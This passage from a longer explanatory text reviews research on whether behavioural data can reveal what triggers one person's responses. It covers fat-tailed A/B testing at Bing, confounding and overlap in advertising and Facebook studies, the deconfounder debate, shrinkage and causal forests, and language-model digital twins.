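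Azevedo and colleagues considered a company deciding which changes to adopt, using figures close to those for Microsoft's search engine, Bing. If adopting a change costs nothing, the company should adopt any change whose estimated benefit is at least 0.47 standard errors above zero. A useless change would look at least that good by luck about a third of the time, so a scientist would dismiss the result. If adoption has a cost equal to a 0.01% loss in quality, the threshold rises to 2.39 standard errors, and at five times that cost it rises to 3.61.

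The argument becomes stronger if effects have fat tails, meaning that most changes do almost nothing but a few have enormous effects. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, worked out when many small tests then beat a few large ones. Suppose the share of ideas with an effect larger than x falls in proportion to 1/x^α, so that a lower α means fatter tails. A test on n users can reliably detect effects larger than some multiple of 1/√n. Adding up the value of the ideas above that threshold gives

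value of one small test ∝ n^((α − 1)/2)

Splitting the same users among four times as many tests leaves each test with a quarter of the users. If α is 2, each test loses half its value, but there are four times as many tests, so the total value doubles. If α is 4, each test keeps only an eighth of its value, and the total halves. Splitting raises the total when α is below 3 and lowers it when α is above 3.

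In about 1,500 Bing experiments, averaging nearly 20 million users each, α was about 1.15 for the share of searches in which users found what they wanted. The average measured effect was 0.001%, and the largest was 1.5%. Azevedo and colleagues estimated that running 20% more experiments, each on fewer users, would increase the expected gain by about 18%. The published version, *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (2020), also recommends testing more ideas in smaller samples when tails are very fat.

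This applies to one person's triggers only if her responses to different cues have fat tails. The Bing experiments don't show that, because they measured average effects across millions of people. Even at Bing, two measures of long-term engagement had α values close to 4, which favours large tests. Azevedo and colleagues warn against extending their results to completely different settings. Failed attempts must also do little harm to later ones, but a person can mute a sender, become suspicious or get bored.

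The outliers must be real as well. Azevedo and colleagues removed experiments with signs of technical faults, because a few faulty results can make ordinary tails look fat. In an unrandomised log, a common cause can also make tails look fat. Payday, for example, could give hundreds of candidate triggers a strong correlation with spending.

Where these conditions hold, a search can work quickly. If one cue raises the woman's chance of stopping at a post from 10% to 50%, it would probably be on the shortlist of 100. If the system tried each shortlisted cue 20 times, the real trigger would produce ten stops on average and a useless cue would produce two. A useless cue would reach ten stops in fewer than one in 100,000 such sets of 20. The whole test would take 2,000 posts, or about 20 days at 100 posts a day, and a bandit algorithm could shorten it by dropping weak cues early. For a decision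 she makes once a month, the same 2,000 tries would take more than 160 years.

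## Confounding in behavioural logs

A cue that turns up in the search and again in a second year of data is probably not a fluke, but it may still have no influence on the person. If it correlates with a woman's spending only because her free evenings lead to both, a longer log will only make the estimate of that correlation more precise.

### Why exposure and behaviour share causes

People partly choose what they see. Someone planning a camping trip searches for tents and so sees tent advertisements, but would probably have bought a tent anyway. People who are more active online also see more of everything. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) point out in *Close Enough?* that users must visit Facebook to see an advertisement there, and that frequent visitors also tend to do more elsewhere on the web, including whatever the advertiser wants them to do.

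Facebook deliberately strengthens the link between seeing an advertisement and already being likely to act on it. It fills each advertising slot by auction, scoring each advertisement on the advertiser's bid, the advertisement's quality and the estimated probability that this user will take the desired action. Facebook keeps updating that estimate during a campaign, so the advertisement goes to people who already look likely to act.

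Moods and events can also confound comparisons within one person's life. Comparing a woman's days removes the influence of things that stay fixed, such as her upbringing, but not of a quarrel or a sleepless night. If she starts looking at tents on Tuesday, she may see tent advertisements on Wednesday and buy a tent on Saturday, even if the advertisements had no effect on the purchase.

Confounding can also hide a real effect. Suppose the café's app sends discounts only to customers who have stopped coming. Visits after a discount will be rare, so discounts will look useless or even harmful, although they bring a few customers back.

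### An advertisement that does nothing

Suppose a platform has 10,000 users. Of these, 2,000 are likely buyers, each with a 20% chance of buying a product this month, and the other 8,000 each have a 2% chance. The platform shows an advertisement for the product to 80% of the likely buyers and 10% of the others, but the advertisement doesn't change anyone's chance of buying.

| | Saw it | Of whom bought | Did not see it | Of whom bought |
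|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely buyers | 1,600 | 320 (20%) | 400 | 80 (20%) |
| Other users | 800 | 16 (2%) | 7,200 | 144 (2%) |
| Everyone | 2,400 | 336 (14%) | 7,600 | 224 (2.9%) |

People who saw the advertisement bought almost five times as often as people who did not, a difference of 11.1 percentage points. An analyst who knows which users are likely buyers can make the same comparison separately among likely buyers and among other users, and the difference disappears in both groups.

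In practice, the analyst can identify likely buyers only imperfectly. Suppose the log contains a label that is correct for 95% of likely buyers and 95% of other users. Comparing users with the same label still gives an apparent effect of 6.0 points. If the label is correct for only 80% of each group, the apparent effect is 9.9 points, and the adjustment removes only a tenth of the error. Adjusting for a variable that predicts purchases well can therefore still leave most of the confounding.

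### Richer data against 663 trials

When commenters pointed to poorly targeted advertising, trevor replied that most advertisers lack the data the largest platforms hold. Gordon and colleagues had much of that data. They used over 5,000 features of each user, including age, interests, recent activity, relevant actions in the previous month and Facebook's own estimate of how likely the user was to respond. They believe this is close to the best data any advertising platform has for the purpose.

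An earlier study by Gordon and other researchers, published in 2019, tested standard methods for evaluating social programmes against 15 large Facebook trials. The newer study used 663 trials that ran in the United States from late 2019. The median trial lasted 30 days and covered about 7.4 million users. Facebook had randomly assigned users to a test group, which could see the advertisement, or a control group, which could not. Comparing the two groups therefore gave the advertisement's true effect, apart from sampling error.

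The researchers then ignored the control group. Within the test group, they compared users who had seen the advertisement (about 77% in a typical trial) with those who had not, and tried to adjust for the differences between them. In one method, matching, they estimated each user's probability of seeing the advertisement and compared users with nearly equal probabilities. In the other, double machine learning, they also predicted how likely each user was to respond.

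The table shows the median lift. Lift is the number of extra responses among people who saw an advertisement, as a percentage of the responses they would have made without it.

| Response | Randomised trial | Matching | Double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 173% | 83% |
| Intermediate, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 176% | 58% |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 64% | 24% |

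Both adjustment methods improved on a plain comparison of exposed and unexposed users in roughly four cases out of five. But double machine learning, the better method overall, still missed the trial's estimate by a median of 115, 103 and 57 percentage points for early, intermediate and late responses.

Gordon and colleagues' results suggest that bias affects the ranking of campaigns as well as the size of the estimates. They acknowledge that a biased estimate need not lead to a wrong decision, and a manipulator might accept exaggerated estimates if the best message still ranked first. For late responses, they sorted the trials into ten groups by lift. The median machine-learning estimate was 29% in the group with a typical lift of 0.2%, but only 9% in the group with a typical lift of 7.5%. The strongest campaigns stood out, with a typical lift of 147% and a median estimate of 168%. However,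 a high estimate was not a reliable sign of a strong campaign, because a quarter of the campaigns in a group with a typical lift of 2% had estimates above 82%.

Gordon and colleagues attribute the failure more to the data than to the models. Exposure depends on billions of separate auctions, and Facebook did not keep the details of each one. To reconstruct why a user did or didn't see an advertisement, an analyst would need to know how likely it was to enter each auction, win it and then appear on the screen. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Tunuguntla, who built his own bidding system, kept these records and recovered the result of a randomised trial. A platform could in principle do the same, but storing all the records would be expensive, and a trial is usually cheaper.

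### When adjustment worked

Eckles and Bakshy (2017) got a much better result, also at Facebook, in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*. They asked how much more likely people are to share a web link after seeing that a friend has shared it. Friends often have similar interests, so a user might have found and shared the link anyway.

Facebook had withheld friends' posts from users' feeds for a small, random share of user-link pairs. Users who saw a friend's post shared the link 0.130% of the time, compared with 0.019% when Facebook withheld it, so seeing the post made sharing the link 6.8 times as likely. Eckles and Bakshy then replaced the randomised control group with 677 million pairs in which the user had not seen a friend's post for reasons unrelated to the experiment.

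| Adjustment | Estimated effect on sharing |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5 times as likely |
| Age, gender, activity and other basic characteristics | 20.0 times |
| Earlier sharing from 3,703 other websites | 13.0 times |
| Basic characteristics and earlier sharing from the same website | 8.8 times |
| All 3,719 variables | 7.4 times |
| Randomised trial | 6.8 times |

The full set of variables removed 97% of the bias, and the remaining difference from the trial was small enough to be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from one variable, the number of links the user had shared from the same website in the previous six months. This variable and a few basic characteristics gave a better estimate than the user's history with thousands of other websites.

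Nobody has isolated why adjustment did so much better here than in the advertising trials, but several differences probably contributed. A friend's post reaches a user largely because the two have similar and fairly stable tastes, which show in what they have shared before. A user sees an advertisement because an auction has just selected that user as likely to respond, and the features in the advertising study did not capture what happened in each auction. Eckles and Bakshy also had a huge pool of unexposed cases, while less than a quarter of the test group in a typical advertising trial was unexposed. Gordon and colleagues found that their estimates had smaller errors when fewer users had seen the advertisement.

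An adjustment good enough to detect a very strong influence can be useless for measuring a weak one. Eckles and Bakshy's best adjustment still underestimated the rate of sharing without exposure by about 9%. This hardly matters when the true effect is nearly sevenfold. But for an advertisement with a true lift of 5%, the same error would produce an estimated lift of 1.05/0.91 − 1, or about 15%, which is three times the true lift.

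Adjusting for confounding also requires a history of similar behaviour. For websites that few users had shared from before the study, all the adjusted estimates remained about as biased as the unadjusted one. A platform may therefore be able to use its log to learn how friends influence a user's habitual sharing. The log is much less useful for learning how to get that user to do something new, such as joining a movement or leaving a job.

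### The problem with describing people exactly

A natural response is to add still more variables until nothing relevant is missing. But adjustment also requires overlap: among people with the same description, some must have received each action. For people with recorded characteristics x, let e(x) be the probability of seeing an advertisement:

e(x) = P(saw it | X = x), with 0 < e(x) < 1

If e(x) is 1 for some description, everyone who fits it saw the advertisement, so the log contains no similar people who didn't see it. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) showed that having both groups for every description becomes very difficult as descriptions grow more detailed, because small differences between the groups add up.

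Suppose half of all users saw an advertisement. Each of many unrelated yes-or-no features is present in 55% of those who saw it and 45% of those who did not. One such feature barely separates the two groups, but together they separate them almost completely:

| Number of features | Exposure guessed correctly | People with at least a 10% chance of both seeing and not seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62% | 100% |
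| 100 | 84% | 52% |
| 400 | 98% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.2% |

With 1,000 features, only about one person in 500 had a realistic chance of both outcomes. An analyst can discard everybody else, a practice called trimming, but will then learn only about a tiny and unusual minority. D'Amour and colleagues proved a general limit:

share of people left after trimming ≤ share of wrong guesses / minimum chance required

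If an analysis keeps only people with at least a 10% chance of being exposed and at least a 10% chance of not being exposed, even the best guess about their exposure is wrong at least 10% of the time. So if the data predict exposure correctly for 99% of people overall, the people kept can make up at most 10% of the population (0.01/0.1).

Real features are less damaging than those in the table because many of them repeat the same information. In the advertising trials, who saw what also depended partly on chance, through scrolling speed, competing bids and other accidents. The models there could distinguish exposed from unexposed users only moderately well, but the estimates were still wrong because important differences were not recorded. Recording more about each user can reduce that problem but make the lack of overlap worse. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes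 this as a tension between the two assumptions that adjustment depends on.

One solution is to assume that the effect is the same for everybody, measure it in the small group with good overlap, and apply the result to everyone else. The assumption may be reasonable for estimating an average, but it rules out individual causal levers from the start.

### Can many causes reveal a hidden one?

Another proposal relies on the large number of variables in a log. If payday leads a woman to see more advertisements, open more shopping apps and read more reviews, these exposures will rise and fall together. An algorithm could perhaps infer payday from this pattern even if nobody recorded it.

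Wang and Blei (2018), in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, developed this idea into a method called the deconfounder. They illustrated it with the question of how much each actor adds to a film's revenue. Genre confounds the comparison because action films employ certain actors and also tend to earn more. The deconfounder models which actors appear together, uses that model to calculate a score for each film, and adjusts for the score when comparing films. The score is supposed to stand in for genre and any other hidden factor that influences the casting of several actors. The method assumes that no hidden factor affects both revenue and the casting of just one actor.

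*Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2020) showed that this was not enough, using an example that can be adapted to advertising. In the advertising version, two advertisements have no effect on purchases. Half of all users are going to buy anyway, and each of them sees exactly one of the two advertisements, chosen by a coin toss. The other half are not going to buy, and each of them sees both or neither, again by a coin toss. Across all users, seeing one advertisement is unrelated to seeing the other, so the pattern of exposures gives no sign of a hidden factor. But because everyone who sees exactly one advertisement buys and nobody else does, an analyst would wrongly conclude that the combination of advertisements determines who buys.

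D'Amour (2019), in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, showed that recording more causes does not generally solve the problem of unobserved confounding. In his numerical example, the same data were consistent with effects of the opposite sign and with effects nearly twice the true size, and this ambiguity can persist however many causes the analyst records. He proved that when there is confounding, such data cannot determine the effects without assumptions about the mathematical form of the relationship.

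Wang and Blei later added assumptions under which the causes reveal the hidden factor with no error as the number of causes approaches infinity. Ogburn and colleagues agreed that adjusting for the factor would then deal with confounding, but pointed out that the original theorems no longer held. The new assumptions also bring back the overlap problem. If a woman's exposures reveal exactly whether it is payday, the log contains no ordinary day with the exposures of a payday, so the analyst cannot separate the effect of the exposures from the effect of payday.

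Grimmer, Knox and Stewart (2020), in *Naïve regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models*, proved that under the deconfounder's own assumptions, an ordinary regression on all the causes does just as well in the limit. Both methods need every hidden factor to influence an unlimited number of causes. On Wang and Blei's film data, both gave the absurd result that Stan Lee, a comic-book writer who appears for about 200 seconds in total in Marvel's superhero films, had increased the films' revenue more than eightfold. The deconfounder's estimate of the revenue due to his cameos was $15.5 billion. Simply adjusting for each film's budget gave far more reasonable estimates.

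Ogburn and colleagues accept that such models can still work when the confounding comes from a shared structure, such as family relationships in genetic data, and further assumptions hold. But behavioural logs are a poor fit because the causes they record can influence one another. In a feed, for example, watching one video changes which videos the platform offers next. Wang and Blei advised against using the method on causes like these, including time series, in a reply to their critics that was also called *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2019).

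### Logs that omit the action

All these methods assume that the log at least records what the person saw, but many large datasets omit this. A shop's sales records may contain every purchase a customer has made but not the advertisements, news or conversations that came before, so no amount of such data can reveal the effect of a message.

*Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues, 2026), a study of how often AI search engines cite particular websites, contains a short proof that also applies to the café. If the café's records show that the irregular customer came on 12 of the last 30 mornings, but don't show when the app sent him discounts, the discounts may have had no effect, or he may have come on four of those mornings only because of a discount. Both histories produce the same records, so no analysis can tell them apart. Adding his heart rate or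 location would not help unless it revealed when the discounts arrived.

Mehri and colleagues, who run a company that sells measurements of this kind, also tested this on 37,808 simulated changes over time. They added effects of 5, 10 and 20 percentage points and ran 500 simulations per condition. An analysis without a record of where anyone had acted never detected any of the effects. With the true record, it detected the 5-point effect 56% of the time and the 20-point effect every time.

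### Randomising what people see

A randomised trial removes confounding even from causes nobody has thought of or recorded. Facebook offers advertisers such trials for free through a tool called Conversion Lift, which produced the data for Gordon and colleagues. In the control group, the advertisement still enters every auction, but when it wins, Facebook shows the runner-up instead. Control users therefore see what they would have seen without the campaign.

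Not everyone in the test group sees the advertisement, and those who do would be more likely to buy even without it. The analysis avoids this problem by comparing the whole test group with the whole control group. In the earlier example, 5.6% of each group would buy, which correctly shows that the advertisement had no effect. If it had raised each viewer's chance of buying by 2 percentage points, 6.08% of the test group would have bought. Dividing the 0.48-point difference between the groups by the 24% of the test group who saw the advertisement gives the 2-point effect on viewers.

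Platforms run randomised trials on news feeds as well as advertisements. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) describes trials in which Meta worked with researchers to change how feeds ranked posts. The changes clearly affected what people saw but had almost no measurable effect on their political attitudes. Bak-Coleman and colleagues warn against concluding that feeds have no influence. A short trial can miss effects that build up over years, and a user with an altered feed still hears from friends whose feeds have not changed.

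Randomisation does not remove noise. Even with millions of users per trial, a quarter of the comparisons that Gordon and colleagues analysed had less than a 50% chance of detecting a 10% lift. These trials also estimate average effects. A platform can learn about one person by randomising what that person sees, but someone who buys or steals an ordinary log cannot randomise the exposures it already records.

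## Predicting one person's response from other people's

A platform that randomises messages across millions of users can measure average effects precisely, even if it has sent each user only a few messages. The main way to make up for having so little data on each person is pooling, which uses other people's responses to estimate how one person will respond.

### How much weight a person's own record deserves

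Suppose a woman has responded to message A three times out of ten and to message B zero times out of ten. Her record suggests that A raises her response rate by 30 percentage points. In the running example, where individual effects have a standard deviation of 3 points, practically nobody has an effect that large, so most of the difference must be luck. Shrinkage corrects for this by pulling her estimate towards the average of other people:

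estimate for her = w × (effect in her own record) + (1 − w) × (average effect among similar people)

The weight w depends on how much people really differ and how noisy her record is:

w = variance between people / (variance between people + noise variance)

A standard deviation of 3 points means a variance between people of 9. For the noise, a single yes-or-no response with a 10% chance has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which is 900 in squared percentage points. After n exposures to each message, each response rate has a noise variance of 900/n, and the difference between the two rates has 1,800/n. Therefore:

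w = 9 / (9 + 1,800/n) = n / (n + 200)

After ten exposures to each message, her own record gets a weight of 1/21, or just under 5%. If the messages work equally well on average, her apparent 30-point effect shrinks to 1.4 points. If B works 2 points better for people like her, the estimate becomes 30/21 − 2 × 20/21, or about −0.5, so the system should keep sending her B even though she has never responded to it.

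Her own record gets half the weight only after she has received each message 200 times. At one message a day, that takes more than a year, and her responses would have to stay the same throughout. The table shows what a system would gain at each stage if it then always sent the message with the higher estimate, and how often it would choose the wrong message.

| Exposures to each message | Weight on own record | Personalisation gain | People who get the worse message |
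|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0.3 points | 43% |
| 50 | 20% | 0.5 points | 35% |
| 200 | 50% | 0.8 points | 25% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 1.1 points | 13% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 1.2 points | 0% |

The gain grows faster than the weight. After 50 exposures to each message, the system already gets almost half of the possible gain, although it still picks the worse message for about a third of people.

These figures depend heavily on how much people differ. If individual effects had a standard deviation of 10 points instead of 3, a person's own record would get half the weight after only 18 exposures to each message.

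A platform can estimate how much people differ in their responses to messages long before it knows which people respond to which message. After 50 exposures to each message, noise alone would give users' estimated effects a variance of 1,800/50 = 36. Real differences with a standard deviation of 3 points would add 9, raising the variance to 45. With enough users, the platform can easily distinguish 45 from 36, even though each user's own estimate is still mostly noise.

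### Finding groups that respond differently

The formula does not specify who counts as similar. Analysts usually decide this using data from a randomised trial, often with uplift models or causal forests.

The simplest uplift model uses two ordinary predictive models. An analyst trains one on everyone who received message A, using characteristics such as age and past purchases to predict who responds, and trains the other in the same way on everyone who received B. For a new person, the analyst subtracts the second model's prediction from the first's. If the models predict a 12% chance of responding to A and 9% to B, the estimated uplift is 3 percentage points.

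This approach is weak because each model learns to predict responses, and most of what predicts responses has nothing to do with the difference between the messages. Both models may become very good at recognising frequent buyers, while small errors in each hide a 3-point difference.

A causal forest looks for the difference directly:

1. Draw a random sample of people from the trial and divide it into two halves.
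2. In the first half, try splitting people by each characteristic, for example into those under and over 40. Keep the split that makes the effect of A compared with B differ most between the two sides.
3. Split each side again in the same way until the groups become small. The result is called a tree.
4. Estimate the effect in each final group from the second half of the sample. Using different people for this step avoids the inflated winners that come from searching and measuring in the same data.
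5. Repeat the process for thousands of samples. For a new person, weight everyone in the trial by how often they land in the same final group as that person, then compare the weighted response rates for A and B.

Both tools estimate the group effect τ(x), so two people with the same recorded characteristics get the same estimate. Adding characteristics narrows the groups, but the estimate still comes from other people. Even if the characteristics include a person's own past responses, the forest uses those responses to find others with a similar history.

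Suppose a forest estimates that people under 40 respond to A 10.5% of the time and to B 9.5% of the time, that the reverse is true for people over 40, and that each group makes up half of all users. Sending each group its better message raises the average response rate from 10% to 10.5%. To gain as much from personal records alone, the system would need about 40 exposures to each message for every user, but with the forest it needs only each user's age.

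But age accounts for only a ninth of the variance in individual effects. Within each age group, effects still have a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so about 36% of the people under 40 get A even though they would respond better to B.

### Why differences between people are costly to detect

Statisticians call a difference in effect between groups an interaction. The rule that estimating an interaction takes 16 times as many people as estimating an average effect comes from Gelman (2018), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. Suppose N people take part in a trial, half of them receive each message, and individual outcomes have a standard deviation of σ. The average effect is the difference between two averages, each from N/2 people:

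standard error of the average effect = √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

Comparing the effect in two equal groups, such as women and men, requires four averages, each from N/4 people:

standard error of the interaction = √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The error in estimating the interaction is twice as large as the error in estimating the average effect. If the interaction is also half the size of the average effect, its signal-to-noise ratio is a quarter as large. Because errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, matching the average effect's ratio requires 4² = 16 times as many people.

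A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting such an interaction. When it does detect one, the estimate is on average more than three times the true size.

The number 16 depends on the assumption that the interaction is half as large as the average effect. When a reader asked what this was based on, Gelman replied that it depends on the application and called it a useful starting point. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* also points out that the answer depends on the shape of the interaction, but adds that interactions are often modest. In a follow-up (2023), Gelman compared three cases with the same average effect of 20:

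| Effect in group 1 | Effect in group 2 | Interaction | People needed, relative to the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 10 | 16 times as many |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 4 times as many |
| 0 | 40 | 40 | The same number |

In all three cases, giving everyone the treatment is at least as good as treating the groups differently, so personalising gains nothing. Two equal groups need different treatments only if the interaction is more than twice the average effect, and an interaction that large takes fewer people to detect than the average effect does. The 16-fold rule is therefore more of an obstacle for researchers who want to know how an effect varies than for a system that only has to choose which message to send.

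For such a system, the number of people needed depends on the absolute size of the difference and the size of the group. In the age example, the effect is +1 point in one group and −1 in the other. Detecting this 2-point interaction with 80% probability takes about 28,000 people who each receive one message, or about 105,000 if age is one of 10,000 candidate characteristics and the analyst applies the Bonferroni correction. A large platform can run that trial in an afternoon. But if a group contains only one user in a hundred, measuring the effect in that group as precisely as the average effect takes 100 times as many users.

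The rule also concerns the chance of a statistically significant result. Gelman notes that it does not generally apply to estimates that use shrinkage. A system can act on weak evidence of an interaction if it gives that evidence little weight.

### From a group to a person

A randomised trial at least measures the true average of the individual effects. But much pooled data comes from comparing different people at one moment, and those comparisons can be misleading about what happens within a person. For example, people who feel more afraid of a situation tend to avoid it more, but this does not show that frightening a particular man will keep him away.

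*Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes a 2018 study in which Fisher and colleagues examined this kind of inference, using six samples in which each person had answered the same questions many times. Across people, the correlations between fear and avoidance were all positive. Within individuals, the two were uncorrelated in one subgroup and negatively correlated in a few people, who seemed more likely to approach a situation when they felt afraid. Variance was up to four times larger within individuals than across the group.

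Hormones show a similar pattern. On average, people with mood disorders have higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol. But *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* describes a study that followed 30 people separately and found large differences in how each person's mood and cortisol moved together. Chance probably explains some of the variation in studies like these, because a correlation from 90 observations is typically off by about 0.1.

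The psychologist Peter Molenaar used ergodicity, a concept from thermodynamics, to explain when results from a group hold for each member. Everybody must follow the same process, and the process must not change over time. An average across many people at one moment then equals the average for one person over a long period. In *The New Person-Specific Paradigm in Psychology*, Molenaar and Campbell (2009) argued that analyses across people apply to individuals only in the rare cases where such conditions hold. MATILDA's online introduction, *Ergodicity in psychology*, explains that Molenaar used this argument to call for more research that follows individuals over time.

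The first condition rules out individual causal levers, so a system looking for personal triggers cannot rely on it.

In practice, a platform can make the weaker assumption that people with similar records respond in fairly similar ways. If it has followed millions of users over time, it can also avoid comparing frightened people with calm ones by estimating how each user's behaviour changes when their circumstances change, then pooling those estimates. Moods and events can still confound the estimates, and the shrinkage formula still determines how much the platform can learn about any one user.

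### Testing whether personalisation helps

One option may be best for everybody even when effects differ between people. *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions* (Li and Brunskill, 2026) illustrates this with a treatment that helps some people much more than others but still beats the alternatives for everyone. Varying effects are therefore necessary for personalisation to improve outcomes, but not sufficient.

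Li and Brunskill's test asks whether this quantity is greater than zero:

ψ = average outcome under the best personalised rule − average outcome under the best single option

A personalised rule assigns options based on recorded characteristics, so ψ can be smaller than the personalisation gain G, which is calculated as if each person's true response rates were known.

Choosing the best rule and the best single option from a dataset and then comparing them in the same data would favour the personalised rule, which is more flexible and so can fit chance patterns more easily. Li and Brunskill avoid this problem by dividing the data into six parts. They use some parts to choose the rule and the best single option, others to model people's outcomes and the probability that they received each option, and another to estimate the gain. They then swap the parts' roles, repeat the whole procedure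 with a new random division of the data, and average the estimates from all the runs.

In the part that provides the estimate, people who would get the same option either way add nothing to the gain. For everyone else, the test takes the predicted difference in outcome and corrects it using the actual outcomes of people who happened to receive the option in question.

| Data | People | Options | Estimated gain |
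|---|---|---|---|
| Job training, with altered wages | 10,214 | Training or no training | $10.10 ± 2.77 a week |
| Depression treatment | 647 | A drug, psychotherapy or both | No significant gain |
| Online courses | 199,517 | Exercises such as making a study plan | 0.18 ± 0.26 percentage points |
| Jokes | 48,447 | Ten popular jokes | 0.134 ± 0.021 on a 5-point scale |

The job-training result shows only that the test can find a gain when there is one. Li and Brunskill used data from Job Corps, an American programme for young people on low incomes, but changed the recorded wages of participants aged 18 and 19. They added $30 a week for those without training and subtracted $5 for those with it, which made training a bad choice for that age group.

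The depression data came from a trial of the drug nefazodone and a form of psychotherapy. An earlier attempt to learn a personalised rule from 50 characteristics of each patient recommended combining both treatments for everyone. Li and Brunskill also found no evidence of a gain from personalising treatment, though with 647 patients they could easily have missed a modest one. A weaker analysis could easily mislead. When they chose the rule in one random half of the data and tested it in the other, they found a significant gain in 8% of the random splits they tried.

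The online-course data are more directly relevant to influence because the exercises were meant to change what people do. The trial covered 247 courses over two and a half years. Only about 10% of students in such courses finish, which is also the response rate in the running example. The estimated gain was 0.18 points and could easily be zero. In the job-training and joke results, dividing the estimate by the figure after the ± sign gives the reported test statistic, so that figure is one standard error. If the same is true here, the data are consistent with a gain of up to about 0.7 points. This limit is loose and applies only to rules that use the six characteristics in the analysis. A platform with more detailed records might do better.

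Choosing a joke for each user produced a clear gain, as one would expect, since the test used each user's ratings of 90 other jokes and sense of humour varies a lot between people. But it raised the average rating by less than 3% of the scale compared with giving everyone the most popular joke. The test also measured how much people liked a joke, which is much easier to change than a vote or a major purchase.

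Li and Brunskill acknowledge that a negative result rules out only the kinds of rule they tried. Their guarantee against false alarms also assumes that one option is best on average, so it does not cover cases in which the options tie because benefits and harms cancel out, as in the running example. The test is also not yet suited to extremely large sets of options, such as advertisements that a generative AI system writes for each individual. Such a system may produce gains that choosing among five or ten fixed messages could not.

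### Digital twins

A digital twin is a language model that receives one person's data and then answers questions as that person would. This is another form of pooling, because the model has learned from text by an enormous number of people and uses the personal data to determine which of them to resemble. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, describe it much like shrinkage. The base model supplies a starting guess about how anyone would answer, and the personal data move that guess towards the individual.

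The most extensive test so far covered 19 studies and 164 outcomes, including attitudes towards hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. Participants first spent almost two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other topics. The researchers gave each person's answers to that person's digital twin. They then invited the same people back for new studies and asked the twins the questions from those studies.

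The researchers measured accuracy as one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 0.833. They also calculated the correlation across people, which shows whether twins give higher answers for people who themselves give higher answers.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
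|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The question only | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All personal data | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Giving twins hundreds of answers about a person, instead of just 14 demographic facts, improved accuracy by 0.002, which was not statistically significant. It did improve the correlation, which can rise when twins get better at ranking people without getting closer to their answers. Suppose two people with the same demographics answer 2 and 4. If both twins answer 3, each is off by one point. If the twins answer 3 and 5, each is still off by one point, but they are in the right order. Ranking is useful for choosing whom to target, so the correlation is probably the more important measure for a manipulator. But a correlation of 0.197 means the twins account for only about 4% of the variation between people.

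The twins' answers also varied less than people's answers for 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were closer to the answers the model gave without personal data than to the answers of the people the twins represented. The main results come from GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, but switching to newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did not improve them.

*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026), a German study, got much better results. The researchers built twins of 500 people from a large household survey and tested the twins on 183 questions they had not seen. The best accuracy in any setup was 0.788. In the setup with the highest correlation, adding 728 answers to basic demographic information raised the correlation from 0.299 to 0.590 and accuracy from 0.717 to 0.767. Most of the improvement came on questions where people did not give the most common answer.

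Kinzinger and Hartmann think their survey contains more information that distinguishes one person from another. The choice of test questions probably matters as well. Kinzinger and Hartmann drew theirs at random from the same survey that supplied the personal data, so the twins' data often included answers to closely related questions. Somebody's job, for example, reveals a good deal about their income. Peng and colleagues asked about new topics, on which answers are harder to predict. Similarly, in Eckles and Bakshy's study of link sharing, a user's history with the same website helped far more than their history with thousands of other sites.

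Digital twins may be least reliable for unusual people. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave language models the Facebook posts of 125 users and asked them to fill in a personality questionnaire as each user. The models did not consistently predict better with the posts than without them, and longer extracts did not steadily reduce the error. In one setup, GPT-4's average error for openness to experience was 0.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, but it was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users and 1.1 for the least open quarter. The models in this study are now old, and stronger ones might infer more from the same posts. Even so, any method with weak evidence should pull its predictions for extreme people towards the average, and a personal lever would matter most for people with unusual responses.

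### Predicting answers and predicting effects

The most relevant favourable result concerns messages meant to change behaviour. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) used data from 301 young smokers who had each rated ten messages about quitting. Each digital twin, a language model simulating one smoker, received that smoker's profile and seven of the ratings, then predicted the other three. The best twins predicted the exact rating on a five-point scale 45% to 49% of the time, depending on the question, compared with at most 39% for other methods. On a scale reduced to positive, neutral and negative, they were right 66% to 75% of the time.

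This shows that a few of a person's own ratings can predict their other ratings better than a long list of characteristics can, but not that the twins could identify which message suited whom. Only the twins received the person's earlier ratings, so their advantage may have come from information about how high or low that person's ratings usually are. That would improve the predicted ratings without improving the choice between messages. Han and colleagues did not compare the twins with a simple rule, such as repeating the person's usual rating, which would have helped to separate the two explanations. The smokers also rated how helpful they thought a message would be, and the study did not measure whether it helped them quit.

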